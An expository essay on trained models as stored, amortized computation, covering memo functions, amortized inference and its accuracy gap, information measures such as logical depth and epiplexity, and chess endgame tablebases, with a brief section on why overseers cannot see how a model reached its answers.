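# Trained Models as Amortized Computation over Public Data

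## What it means for a model to store computation

A trained model is a computer program that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusted in advance using games, measurements or text. Modern chess engines, language models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, are all trained models. Each computes what follows from its input. A chess engine takes a position and returns the best move it can find. AlphaFold takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and returns the shape the protein folds into. A language model takes a description of an experiment and returns the likely result.

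In all three cases, a sufficiently patient reasoner could work out the answer, as far as anything determines it, from public material: the rules of chess, the archives of protein sequences and measured structures, and the published literature. This would take an enormous amount of work, often comparable to the work of producing the model. The model answers quickly because its developers did that work beforehand and its weights hold the results. This is amortized computation, which means doing work once and storing the results so that many later questions can be answered with little further work. Accountants use "amortize" for spreading a cost over the years in which it brings a return.

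Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers. Some of it may go to search, examining many candidate moves or solutions when the question arrives instead of relying on stored conclusions. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another model or of a search program, and so turns the results of search into weights.

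The source material is the body of rules, records and texts from which someone says a conclusion can be derived. Whether the claim is true depends on what that material includes. For example, a forecast may follow from the whole medical literature but not from the ten papers a reviewer has read. The overseer is the person, team or weaker system that must judge whether the model's answers or actions are good.

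### From memo functions to amortized inference

Storing computation is a much older practice than the neural networks that now depend on it. Hughes (1985) credits its simplest form, the memo function, to Donald Michie of Edinburgh. In *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning* (1968), Michie wanted computers to learn from experience so that they could speed up their own programs while running them. In his scheme, which Popplestone (1998) quotes at length in a summary of the same title, every function has a "rule part", a procedure for computing its value, and a "rote part", a table of values already found. The machine uses whichever is more expedient, and it adds each value it computes by rule to the table. Michie's example was the factorial. A program that has already computed the factorial of 20 needs only one more multiplication to find the factorial of 21.

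Such a table helps only with questions that have come up before, or with questions built from them. Michie also let the rule modify itself to agree better with the table. Training works in a recognisably similar way. A neural network fitted to a stock of solved problems is a rule adjusted to match a table, and it also gives answers for entries the table lacks. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* makes the same distinction between a look-up table and amortized inference, which can generalize to new inputs.

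Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, distinguished two uses of knowledge in problem-solving. A problem-solver needs enough knowledge for the solution to be deducible in principle. Any further knowledge is valuable because it avoids or greatly reduces search. His best example is a puzzle of John McCarthy's. Two opposite corner squares are removed from a chequerboard, and the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes can exactly cover the remaining 62 squares. Trial and error involves a huge number of combinations, and on a larger board it becomes hopeless. But the two missing corners have the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists. Both facts follow from the statement of the puzzle. Someone who has noticed them can immediately answer for a board of any even size, despite having no more data than anyone else.

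The term "amortized" came to this subject through statistics. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces it to a group of papers on inference from around 2013 and 2014. In one of them, *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (2013), Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman start by asking how people can recognise a word or a face within a few hundred milliseconds when the calculations that seem to describe this recognition well are slow. They answer that brains and robots meet many similar problems and should not solve each one from scratch.

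Stuhlmüller and colleagues' method works on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables that depend on one another with stated probabilities, as a symptom depends on a disease. Running the network forwards, from disease to symptom, is easy. Inference runs it backwards, from symptom to disease, and a standard program starts over for every patient. Their method estimates the backward probabilities in advance, from samples left over from earlier problems, and uses them to propose explanations for new observations. They trained the program on ten problems in a network of 120 variables and tested it on a different problem. With little training, the stored probabilities did more harm than good because the program rejected most of the large changes proposed from them. With more samples, it reached accurate answers sooner than the ordinary method. The program tests each proposal against the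 original network, so poor stored probabilities waste time but don't bias the final answer.

In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) tested whether people reuse their own inferences. They pointed out that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different questions. They told 146 subjects about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior has defected and 0.3 if the superior has stayed loyal. The smaller question was whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given what two subordinates did. The larger question was whether the general at the top had defected, given what the same two subordinates and one other middle-ranking officer did. Answering the smaller question completes part of the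 computation needed for the larger one.

Half the subjects answered the smaller question first and half answered it last. Gershman and Goodman calculated what each subject's answer to the larger question would be if the subject had reused their answer to the smaller one. The calculated and actual answers correlated when the smaller question came first (r = 0.28), but not when it came last (r = −0.11, not significantly different from zero). A control question with a similar structure, but no smaller question leading up to it, showed no correlation in either order. In a second experiment, which measured response times, subjects answered the larger question faster only if the smaller one had come first.

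A correlation of 0.28 is modest, and the officer task is a toy problem. Still, subjects who misjudged the middle-ranking officer tended to carry that mistake into their judgment of the general, which shows that reuse can spread errors as well as save work.

Amos gives the general form of amortization. Let $x$ be a question and $f(y;x)$ a measure of how bad the answer $y$ is, so that the right answer $y^\star(x)$ is the $y$ that minimizes $f$. Solving from scratch means searching for that minimum for every $x$. Amortizing means training a model $\hat y_\theta(x)$, with weights $\theta$, to map $x$ directly to an answer. Amos calls the model fully amortized if it doesn't use $f$ after training, and semi-amortized if it still uses $f$ to compute answers. By analogy, a chess network that outputs a move in a single pass is fully amortized, and an engine that combines the network with search falls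 between full amortization and solving from scratch.

### When storing pays

Suppose the up-front work costs $T$, a stored answer costs $a$, and a fresh answer costs $s$, with $s$ larger than $a$. After $n$ questions, storing has cost $T + na$ and answering afresh has cost $ns$. The two are equal at

$$n = \frac{T}{s-a},$$

and storing is cheaper from there on. Take $T = 900$, $s = 10$ and $a = 1$, in any unit of computation. The break-even point is 900/9, or 100 questions. Someone with ten questions would spend 910 units by storing and 100 by working each one out. Someone with a thousand questions would spend 1,900 against 10,000.

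In practice, the difference between $s$ and $a$ can be far larger. Amos reports that a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 small optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. At those speeds, the time saved would make up for an hour of training after 450 batches.

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, measured the trade-off in language models. They split mathematics problems into a background text and a question, and let the model reason about the background before the question arrived. The model's notes then replaced the original text in the prompt. Because quick answers cost more to serve, they priced each token (word fragment) generated while the user waits at ten times one generated beforehand. Preparation was less cost-effective when there were few questions per background text, but with ten it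 cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. The advantage also depended on how much the model could reason after the question arrived, and at the highest budgets it did slightly better without preparation.

The formula assumes that a stored answer is as good as a fresh one. Suppose instead that a fraction $p$ of stored answers fall short and someone has to work those out afresh. Each question then takes $a + ps$ computation on average, and the break-even point moves to $T/((1-p)s - a)$. If one answer in five falls short in the example above, the break-even point rises from 100 questions to about 129. If nine in ten fall short, storing answers never saves computation. The corrected formula still assumes that someone can identify the bad answers with little effort.

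### The amortization gap

Storing computation does not have to make the answers less accurate. Databases build an index once and then look up exact answers in it. *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class* (2025) studies an extreme case, in which a program first builds tables in time proportional to the size of its input and can then answer each question in a fixed time, regardless of input size. The answers are exact results of a precisely defined operation chosen beforehand.

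Learned weights have to serve a far wider range of questions, and one set of weights rarely gives every question its best answer. The shortfall has a name, the amortization gap, which Polson, Sokolov and Soyer (2026), in *Everything Is Prediction*, define as the excess loss of a single shared map compared with inference done separately for each case. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured it. A variational autoencoder is a model that describes each image by a few hidden variables. One of its parts, the encoder, looks at an image and estimates those variables in a single step. Cremer and colleagues compared this estimate, $q$, with the best estimate of the same mathematical form, $q^*$, which they found by a separate optimization for every image. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the score that training tries to raise (a lower bound on the log-probability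 of the image), then

$$\text{amortization gap} = \mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q].$$

For the simplest kind of encoder, the gap was 1.34 nats on handwritten digits, 4.22 on small pictures of clothing and 37.47 on simplified colour photographs. (One nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) The gap's share of the total inference error also grew, from about half on the digits to about 70% on the photographs. A larger encoder narrowed the gap on the clothing pictures to 3.09 nats. These images were from the training set, so the loss cannot come from unfamiliar material. It comes from using one shared procedure instead of optimizing separately for each image.

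Models make larger errors on unfamiliar material because training reduces the average error over the questions it draws on, each weighted by how often it appears. A question that makes up one millionth of the training material has one millionth of the weight, so even a gross error on it barely changes the average. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained networks to predict sequences of 256 symbols from a source for which an exact prediction algorithm exists. The networks matched that algorithm almost perfectly. On sequences of 1,024 symbols from the same kind of source, the exact algorithm worked as well as before, but LSTMs, an older type of network, got somewhat worse, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, failed badly.

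Lin and colleagues found a milder version of the same dependence. Preparation helped the model more when a question was easier to predict from its background text.

Fresh computation can recover some of the loss. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) built encoders that revise their estimate several times, each time using a signal of how the score would change. These outperformed single-step encoders on several image and text datasets. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), an article on vision, places the two approaches on a continuum from a single pass, which is fully amortized, to many rounds of correction. Better network design also helps, but only partly. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyses networks that summarise $n$ observations by averaging them. Part of their amortization gap shrinks in proportion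 to $1/n$, or $1/n^2$ with a richer summary. A separate error, caused by how these networks handle the observed values, stays the same size regardless of the number of observations.

### What the overseer sees

An answer does not show how it was produced. An entry of 720 in Michie's table looks the same whether the program calculated it or somebody typed it in. A search program can print the lines of play it examined, so a reader can look for one it missed. A fully amortized model has no such record, because the work happened during training and left only weights. Its reply to a question far from anything in training can be as fluent as its reply to a common one. It is also hard to recover the method from the weights. For networks that play chess without explicit search, Genewein and colleagues call a full account of the internal algorithms an open challenge.

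Michie anticipated a version of the difficulty in a 1973 article, where he reported on a working party that had met at Lake Como the year before to consider the computer networks that might one day run a city's telephones, traffic and banks. The working party thought the danger was that city dwellers would come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. It suggested auditing procedures for programs, research on programs that understand other programs, and programs that teach the users.

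The overseer of a trained model may have every rule, record and paper from which a conclusion follows and still be unable to tell whether the conclusion is right. Does the overseer lack information or computation, and what would it take to supply it?

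## How a conclusion can be news to someone who already has the data

According to classical information theory, a model gives no new information to an overseer who has its training data and knows the training procedure, however much computation the training took. This is a theorem, but it seems to conflict with experience. In *Computation and Civilization*, Charles Bennett (2013) spoke of the "irony of inscrutability", which is having information but lacking the computing power to use it. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure what the theorem leaves out.

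### The data processing inequality

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory measures information by surprise. An outcome of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and an outcome that is certain carries none. The entropy $H(X)$ of an uncertain quantity $X$ is the average number of bits carried by its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ is the average number of bits by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$.

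Let $W$ be a fact about the world, $X$ some data that bear on it, and $Y$ anything that a program computes from $X$ alone, with or without random numbers. The data processing inequality is

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W).$$

Suppose $W$ is a patient's disease and $X$ is a scan. Sharpening the scan with software can't add evidence about the disease. Similarly, a deterministic function $f$ can't increase entropy, so $H(f(X)) \le H(X)$.

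Andrey Kolmogorov's measure applies to a single object, such as one file, and needs no probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. For a million zeros it is tiny, and for a record of a million coin tosses it is almost always close to a million bits. The counterpart of the data processing inequality is

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

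where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. One way to print $f(x)$ is to run the shortest program for $x$, hand the result to a program for $f$, and print what comes out. The shortest program for $f(x)$ can't be longer than that combination.

Now let $D$ be the training data and $A$ the complete training procedure, including the code, the settings and the seed (starting value) of the random-number generator. The weights are $M = A(D)$. Anyone who holds $D$ can print $M$ by running $A$, so

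$$K(M \mid D) \le K(A) + c,$$

where $K(M \mid D)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $M$ when it has $D$ as input. Suppose the weights fill a terabyte and the training procedure a megabyte. For a person with the data, the terabyte then amounts to at most about a megabyte of information. For a person who also has the procedure, it amounts to almost nothing. The bound is the same whether $A$ runs for a second or for a million years. An unlimited reasoner, for whom computation is free, would learn nothing from receiving $M$.

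The result looks strangest where there is hardly any data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by either classical measure the finished program contains almost no information, although its weights take up megabytes and it plays better than any human. A blog article on the paper, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, extends the point to mathematics. A short program can list all finite strings and keep those that Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, accepts as theorems, so the entire collection has low Kolmogorov complexity.

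The inequality still holds. Computation can't supply a measurement that nobody made, or settle a question that the data leave open. But the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to get from the data to the answer, so by its measure, the owner of the data already has a conclusion that would take a century to derive.

### Dynamic probability and logical omniscience

Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, even before anyone has done the arithmetic. In *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), the statistician I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that can change through thought or calculation, without any new observation. For example, a person who is unsure whether 12³ = 1728 can become sure by multiplying. Similarly, the definition of π fixes its millionth digit, but someone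 who hasn't computed that digit can reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 1/10.

If $p$ is the current dynamic probability of a true statement, then $-\log p$ measures the information about it that is still available by calculation. For an unknown digit of π, this is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, before the calculation and zero afterward. Shannon's measure is zero both times, because the digit was never random. Good's quantity describes a particular reasoner at a particular moment, so two people with the same data can differ in how much they still have to learn from it. It doesn't measure the work involved, so an unknown digit of π counts as 3.3 bits whether it is the hundredth or the trillionth.

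Good dropped the assumption that philosophers call logical omniscience. Garber explains where it comes from in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities, usually require beliefs to be coherent, meaning that no series of bets based on them would lose money in every possible state of the world. A logical truth holds in every possible state, so a bet against it always loses. A coherent reasoner must therefore be certain of every logical truth. Garber finds this absurd. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above one million (1,000,003) is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

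The assumption also spoils the Bayesian account of ordinary science. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity with an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Let $T$ be the theory and $e$ the old observation. Because $e$ is already certain, $P(e) = 1$ and $P(e \mid T) = 1$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T \mid e) = \frac{P(T)\,P(e \mid T)}{P(e)} = P(T).$$

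The observation apparently can't raise anyone's confidence in the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this as an objection to Bayesianism. Garber replies that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that the theory entails the observation, not because of the observation itself. Einstein had both the theory and the data before he derived the observation from the theory. A logically omniscient Einstein would have seen the connection as soon as he wrote the theory down.

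Garber considers letting probabilities change as a reasoner learns logical facts, which is close to Good's proposal, and finds it too permissive. A scientist who discovers that $T$ entails $e$ must set $P(e \mid T)$ to 1 and adjust other beliefs to fit, but there are many ways to do this, some of which lower the probability of $T$. Also, if reasoners have to be coherent only when inquiry ends, probability theory places few limits on what they may believe before then. Garber instead tries to relax omniscience while keeping coherence. His criticism concerns how a reasoner should revise beliefs, and he and Good agree that a derivation can be news.

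### Logical depth

In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a way to measure the computational work behind a piece of data. One of his examples is a table that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions that astronomers used to calculate it. It is valuable because it saves its owner from repeating the calculation. A list of coin tosses contains a great deal of information but is worth very little.

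Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes the logical depth of an object as the plausible number of computational steps in its history. To make this exact, suppose someone writes a computer program by tossing a coin for every bit. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the program prints $x$ and halts, and $P_t(x)$ the probability that it does so within $t$ steps. Then $x$ is $t$ deep with $b$ bits of confidence if

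$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}.$$

Given that a random program printed $x$, the chance that it took at most $t$ steps is below $2^{-b}$. With $b = 20$, that is less than one in a million.

The confidence parameter is necessary because any string can come from a fast program that contains the string and prints it, so nobody can completely rule out a quick origin. But such a program is long, and each extra bit halves the chance of producing it by coin tosses. If a much shorter but slower program exists, it accounts for nearly all of the probability, and a quick origin becomes implausible. Bennett (2012) rephrased the definition in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* An object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than $d$ steps could be at least $s$ bits shorter. Any explanation that has the object arising quickly then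 includes $s$ bits of unnecessary assumptions.

Under this definition, a record of coin tosses is shallow, because no program for it is much shorter than one that simply prints it. A string of zeros is shallow too, because a short program prints it quickly. The second million digits of π may be deep, though Bennett noted that this was unproven. A short program can produce them by computing π and discarding the first million digits, but it is slow, and Bennett knew of no program that was both short and fast.

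Depth obeys what Bennett calls the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett also defines the depth of one object relative to another. An object $y$ is deep relative to $x$ if every near-minimal program for computing $y$ from $x$ runs slowly. If $x$ is an archive of data and $y$ is a model's weights, this is a good description of how amortized computation would look from outside.

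It is harder to tell whether any real model fits the description. Training compute gives an upper limit on the depth of the weights relative to the data, since the training run is one way of producing them. A lower limit would require a proof that no equally simple program produces the weights faster. Bennett says such proofs are always possible in principle but more difficult, and no general procedure can calculate depth. A large amount of training compute might therefore mean that the conclusions are deep, or only that the training method is inefficient.

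Depth is evidence that a long computation took place, but it doesn't measure how much a reader could learn from the result. Bennett once picked up the pull-tab of a beer can and judged this worthless object to be nearly as deep as the civilization that made it, because nothing else could plausibly have produced it.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Other researchers still measure information in bits, as Shannon did, but for an observer with limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced a forerunner of this work, V-information. It replaces entropy with the lowest average surprise that any predictor in a chosen family, such as all predictors of a certain size, can achieve. Processing data can increase the information these predictors can use. For example, a decrypted message is more useful to a limited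 predictor than the encrypted one, although a reasoner with unlimited computing power could extract the same content from either.

Finzi and colleagues see two shortcomings in that approach. It limits the computation for running a predictor but not for finding one, and it measures only how unpredictable the data remain, not how much the predictor had to learn. Their own measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), starts from a two-part code for sending a dataset. The sender first transmits a program that describes the data's regularities, then whatever the program fails to predict. A longer program lengthens the first part but may shorten the second, and the best program is the one that gives the shortest total message.

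Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can, within $T$ steps, assign a probability to any possible dataset and also generate random samples. For a random dataset $X$, the best program for an observer with time limit $T$ is

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\},$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits. The two parts of the cost have separate names:

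$$S_T(X) = |P^\star|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)\big].$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the structure the observer can extract. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

Suppose a dataset is 1,000 bits long. A fast 100-bit program predicts it well enough to leave 600 bits of surprise, for a total of 700. A slow 150-bit program leaves only 50, for a total of 200. For an observer without time to run the slow program, the data have $S_T = 100$ and $H_T = 600$. For an observer with enough time to run it, the same data have $S_T = 150$ and $H_T = 50$, so 550 bits that looked like noise to the first observer are predictable to the second.

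The clearest theorems concern pseudorandom generators, which are the basis of much of cryptography. Such a generator $G$ stretches a random key of $k$ bits into a string of $n$ bits. No program running in polynomial time, the theorist's usual standard of feasibility, can tell the string from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage $\varepsilon(k)$. Writing $U_k$ for a random key, Finzi and colleagues prove that

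$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c, \qquad S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon(k).$$

If the generator stretches a 256-bit key into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. For an observer who lacks the key and has only a feasible amount of computing time, the output has a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and an epiplexity close to a small constant.

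The proof uses compression as a test for randomness. A fast program $P$ that assigns probabilities to $n$-bit strings saves at least $t$ bits on a string when it gives that string a probability of $2^{-(n-t)}$ or more. Because probabilities add up to 1, there are at most $2^{n-t}$ such strings, so coin tosses produce one of them with probability at most $2^{-t}$. If the generator produced them noticeably more often, $P$ could be used to distinguish the output from coin tosses, which the definition of $G$ rules out. The chance of saving at least $t$ bits on the generator's output is therefore at most $2^{-t} + \varepsilon(k)$. Summing over $t$ gives an average saving of at most $1 + n\varepsilon(k)$ bits. Nearly all $n$ bits remain unpredictable, and since a total of $n + c$ bits is always achievable, the best program must be very short.

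A further theorem shows that the time-bounded entropy of the output exceeds that of the key by at least $n-k$ bits, the full length that the generator adds, apart from a constant and the small term $n\varepsilon(k)$. A deterministic program has thus turned 256 unpredictable bits into about a million, which Shannon's entropy does not allow. The theorem does not resolve the puzzle about AlphaZero, though, because it proves that computation can create apparent randomness but does not address whether it can create learnable structure.

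The result also depends on what the observer already has. With the key, anyone can reproduce the whole string quickly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, describes a similar effect with simulated data. If a learner receives the simulator's source code, the epiplexity of the data given that code can collapse. But the code helps only an observer with time to run it. Someone who knows the rules of chess can write a short program that plays perfectly by following every line to the end, but no one has enough computing time to run it.

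### What networks extract from simple rules

To find out whether computation also creates structure, Finzi and colleagues turned to experiments. No one can search through all programs, so they used neural networks. Their simpler estimate comes from a training curve. Let $P_i$ be the network just before it sees the $i$-th piece of data $Z_i$, and $P_M$ the finished network. Then

$$S_T \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \Big( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \Big).$$

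If four pieces take 8, 5, 3 and 3 bits as they arrive, and the finished network would need 3 bits for each, the estimate is (8 − 3) + (5 − 3) = 7 bits. The estimate is low for random data, because the network never improves, and for trivial data, because it improves at once and then stops. A second, more rigorous method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions.

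Finzi and colleagues ran an experiment with elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new state based on its old state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight yes-or-no entries specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens.

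They compared three rules. Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left-hand neighbour. If the ends of the row are joined, 48 steps only shift the pattern 48 places, because the inversions cancel out. The models learned this almost immediately, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, the models made no progress and predicted the final row no better than chance, so time-bounded entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide with one another. Predictions under this rule improved slowly throughout training, and the data had moderate time-bounded entropy and high epiplexity.

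The three rules have practically the same Kolmogorov complexity, since eight bits specify any of them. Applying each rule 48 times also takes the same amount of work. But rule 30 produced noise, while rule 54 produced something a network could store. A large computation therefore doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn from the result.

A follow-up with rule 54 varied the observer's compute. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others, called looped models, could work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Finzi and colleagues attribute this rise to the networks learning more kinds of moving pattern and more of the collisions. Past a certain amount of compute, the looped models suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply. The likely reason is that they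 had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, so they no longer needed a catalogue of patterns. An observer with less compute couldn't run all those steps and relied on stored structure instead. Finzi and colleagues think such reversals are uncommon and expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data.

### Working backwards

Deriving a conclusion often means running a process in reverse. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the culprit's name in a murder mystery, a reader has to work it out from the clues. The author may have picked the culprit first and written the clues to fit.

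In one experiment, a network was given a starting row of 32 cells with the first $h$ cells missing and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. Generating this data is easy, but predicting it well required working out which of the $2^h$ possible starting rows were consistent with the cells revealed so far. The compute needed for this grew exponentially with $h$, and the measured epiplexity rose as more cells had to be inferred. The network learned to infer the missing cells, a procedure that is not in the program that generated the data.

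Real chess records gave a similar result. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on games from the website Lichess written as a list of moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. The final position can be worked out mechanically from the moves, but inferring the moves from the position requires some idea of how such positions come about. Both versions contain the same total information in Shannon's sense. With enough compute, however, the version with the position first had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so it was harder to predict, but the model learned more from it. At small compute budgets the difference disappeared, probably because both models learned only surface statistics.

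Finzi and colleagues then trained both models further on two new tasks. The models solved chess puzzles equally well, but the one that had learned to work backwards was clearly more accurate at judging how far ahead one side was. This fits the idea that it had a better internal picture of the board, though the evidence is a single comparison between two ways of writing out the same games.

### How well the measure holds up

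The proofs establish much less epiplexity than the experiments suggest. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), Finzi and colleagues prove that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For a trillion bits, the base-2 logarithm is about 40. They describe this as a very modest amount, far below the growth they estimate for some natural data. The proof is a counting argument and doesn't produce an example. The claim that chess games or written text contain a lot of learnable structure is therefore based on measurement.

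The measurements depend on the networks used to make them. The training-curve estimate subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result needn't be a bound, and the program it describes isn't guaranteed to run within the time limit. It is typically several times larger than the student-and-teacher estimate, although the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. With Rule 54, a researcher who had tried only direct networks would have missed the short program and reported a high epiplexity at budgets where the true figure is much lower. Estimates for text or images could also turn out to be too high if someone found a better kind of network.

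Subject to those reservations, a comparison of natural data at a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP estimated that web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

Bennett objected to measures like epiplexity before epiplexity existed. His 2012 article discusses complextropy, a measure proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that also counts the bits in a short and efficient program. Bennett argued that counting bits is generally the wrong way to capture organized complexity, and that the better measure is the computation needed to produce an object from a near-minimal description. Depth concerns how much work a person would save by receiving the result, while epiplexity concerns how much there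 is to learn from it.

Neither measures whether the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, since a model may learn a great deal that is irrelevant to it. They do suggest that structure learned from one kind of data will often carry over to others. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call that hypothesis "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper. To test it, they trained a small language model on each of five kinds of text and found that epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on seven other tasks (r = 0.88). With five data points, that correlation is only borderline significant.

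Su and colleagues also built a method that chooses training data by its expected gain in epiplexity. Models with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) trained on data chosen this way averaged 39.5% accuracy on ten tasks, against 39.4% with the best existing method and 38.7% with no selection. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 43.3%, 42.8% and 42.2%. Both the gains and the models are small, and the method maximizes a stand-in for epiplexity.

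*PRECOCIAL* (2026) reports a broader but weaker link across 26 programs that generate artificial data for the early training of language models. Models trained on data with more epiplexity were generally better at predicting Wikipedia text later (the rank correlation between epiplexity and prediction error was −0.64). Time-bounded entropy had no such relationship. But within a single search for better programs, epiplexity predicted model quality poorly. In two of three searches, data from a fifth-round program had more epiplexity than data from the final program, but the final program produced the better model.

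As a shortcut, some researchers train networks to maximize a formula that approximates epiplexity and takes much less computation. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) prove in *Compositional Objectives* that two ways of representing the same images can have identical scores on this formula even though one allows perfect classification and the other allows classification no better than chance. The proof applies to the approximation, not to epiplexity itself, but it is a reason to be careful about measuring structure with any single number.

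There is also disagreement over how far computation can go without new data. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) presents an information-theoretic argument that a language model training on its own outputs in a closed loop can't add information. For facts about the outside world, this follows from the data processing inequality. AlphaZero is not a counterexample, because the rules of chess already determine everything it learned. A closed loop can make consequences of the starting material usable, but it doesn't always do so. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found that when language models trained on problems they had generated, epiplexity fluctuated dramatically from round to round instead of rising steadily.

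## Chess and self-play: conclusions drawn from rules alone

Chess programs need the least source material of the three kinds of model. The rules fit on a few pages, and they determine whether perfect play by both sides from any given position leads to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

The argument runs backwards from the end of the game. No game can go on forever, because the rules impose a draw after a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move. Every line of play therefore ends in a position with a known result. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a position $s$ to the player about to move: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the legal move $a$ leads to the position $s_a$, then

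$$V(s) = \max_a \big(-V(s_a)\big).$$

The formula has a minus sign because the opponent moves next, and one player's win is the other's loss. Suppose a player has three legal moves, leading to positions worth 1, 0 and 1 to the opponent. The middle move is best, and the position is a draw. Anyone who applied the formula to every position, starting from the final ones, would eventually reach the opening position and know the value of chess.

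Chess has far too many legal positions for a computer to value every one. Tromp's *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* bases its estimate on a sample of two million random positions. Tromp and many helpers determined whether each was legal, either by producing a game that reaches it or by proving that no game can. A billion computers that each valued a billion positions per second would need about 15 billion billion years to value them all. Proving only the result of the opening position would take less work, since a proof can ignore many bad moves, but nobody has come close to doing this for chess. Researchers did it in 2007 for checkers, which has roughly the square root of the number of positions in chess.

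### Endgame tablebases

For positions with few pieces, the backward calculation is feasible and produces an endgame tablebase, a file that gives the exact value of every position with certain pieces. For example, with king and queen against king, there are at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 ways to place the three pieces after removing mirror images. A program first marks every position where the lone king is in checkmate. Next it marks the positions where White can reach one of those in a single move, then those where every move by Black leads to a marked position, and so on. When a round adds nothing new, all the unmarked positions are draws.

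Larger tables depend on smaller ones. A capture in a seven-piece ending leads to a six-piece ending, so the six-piece tables must be built first. A pawn that reaches the far side becomes another piece, so the tables without pawns are built before those with one pawn, which are built before those with two.

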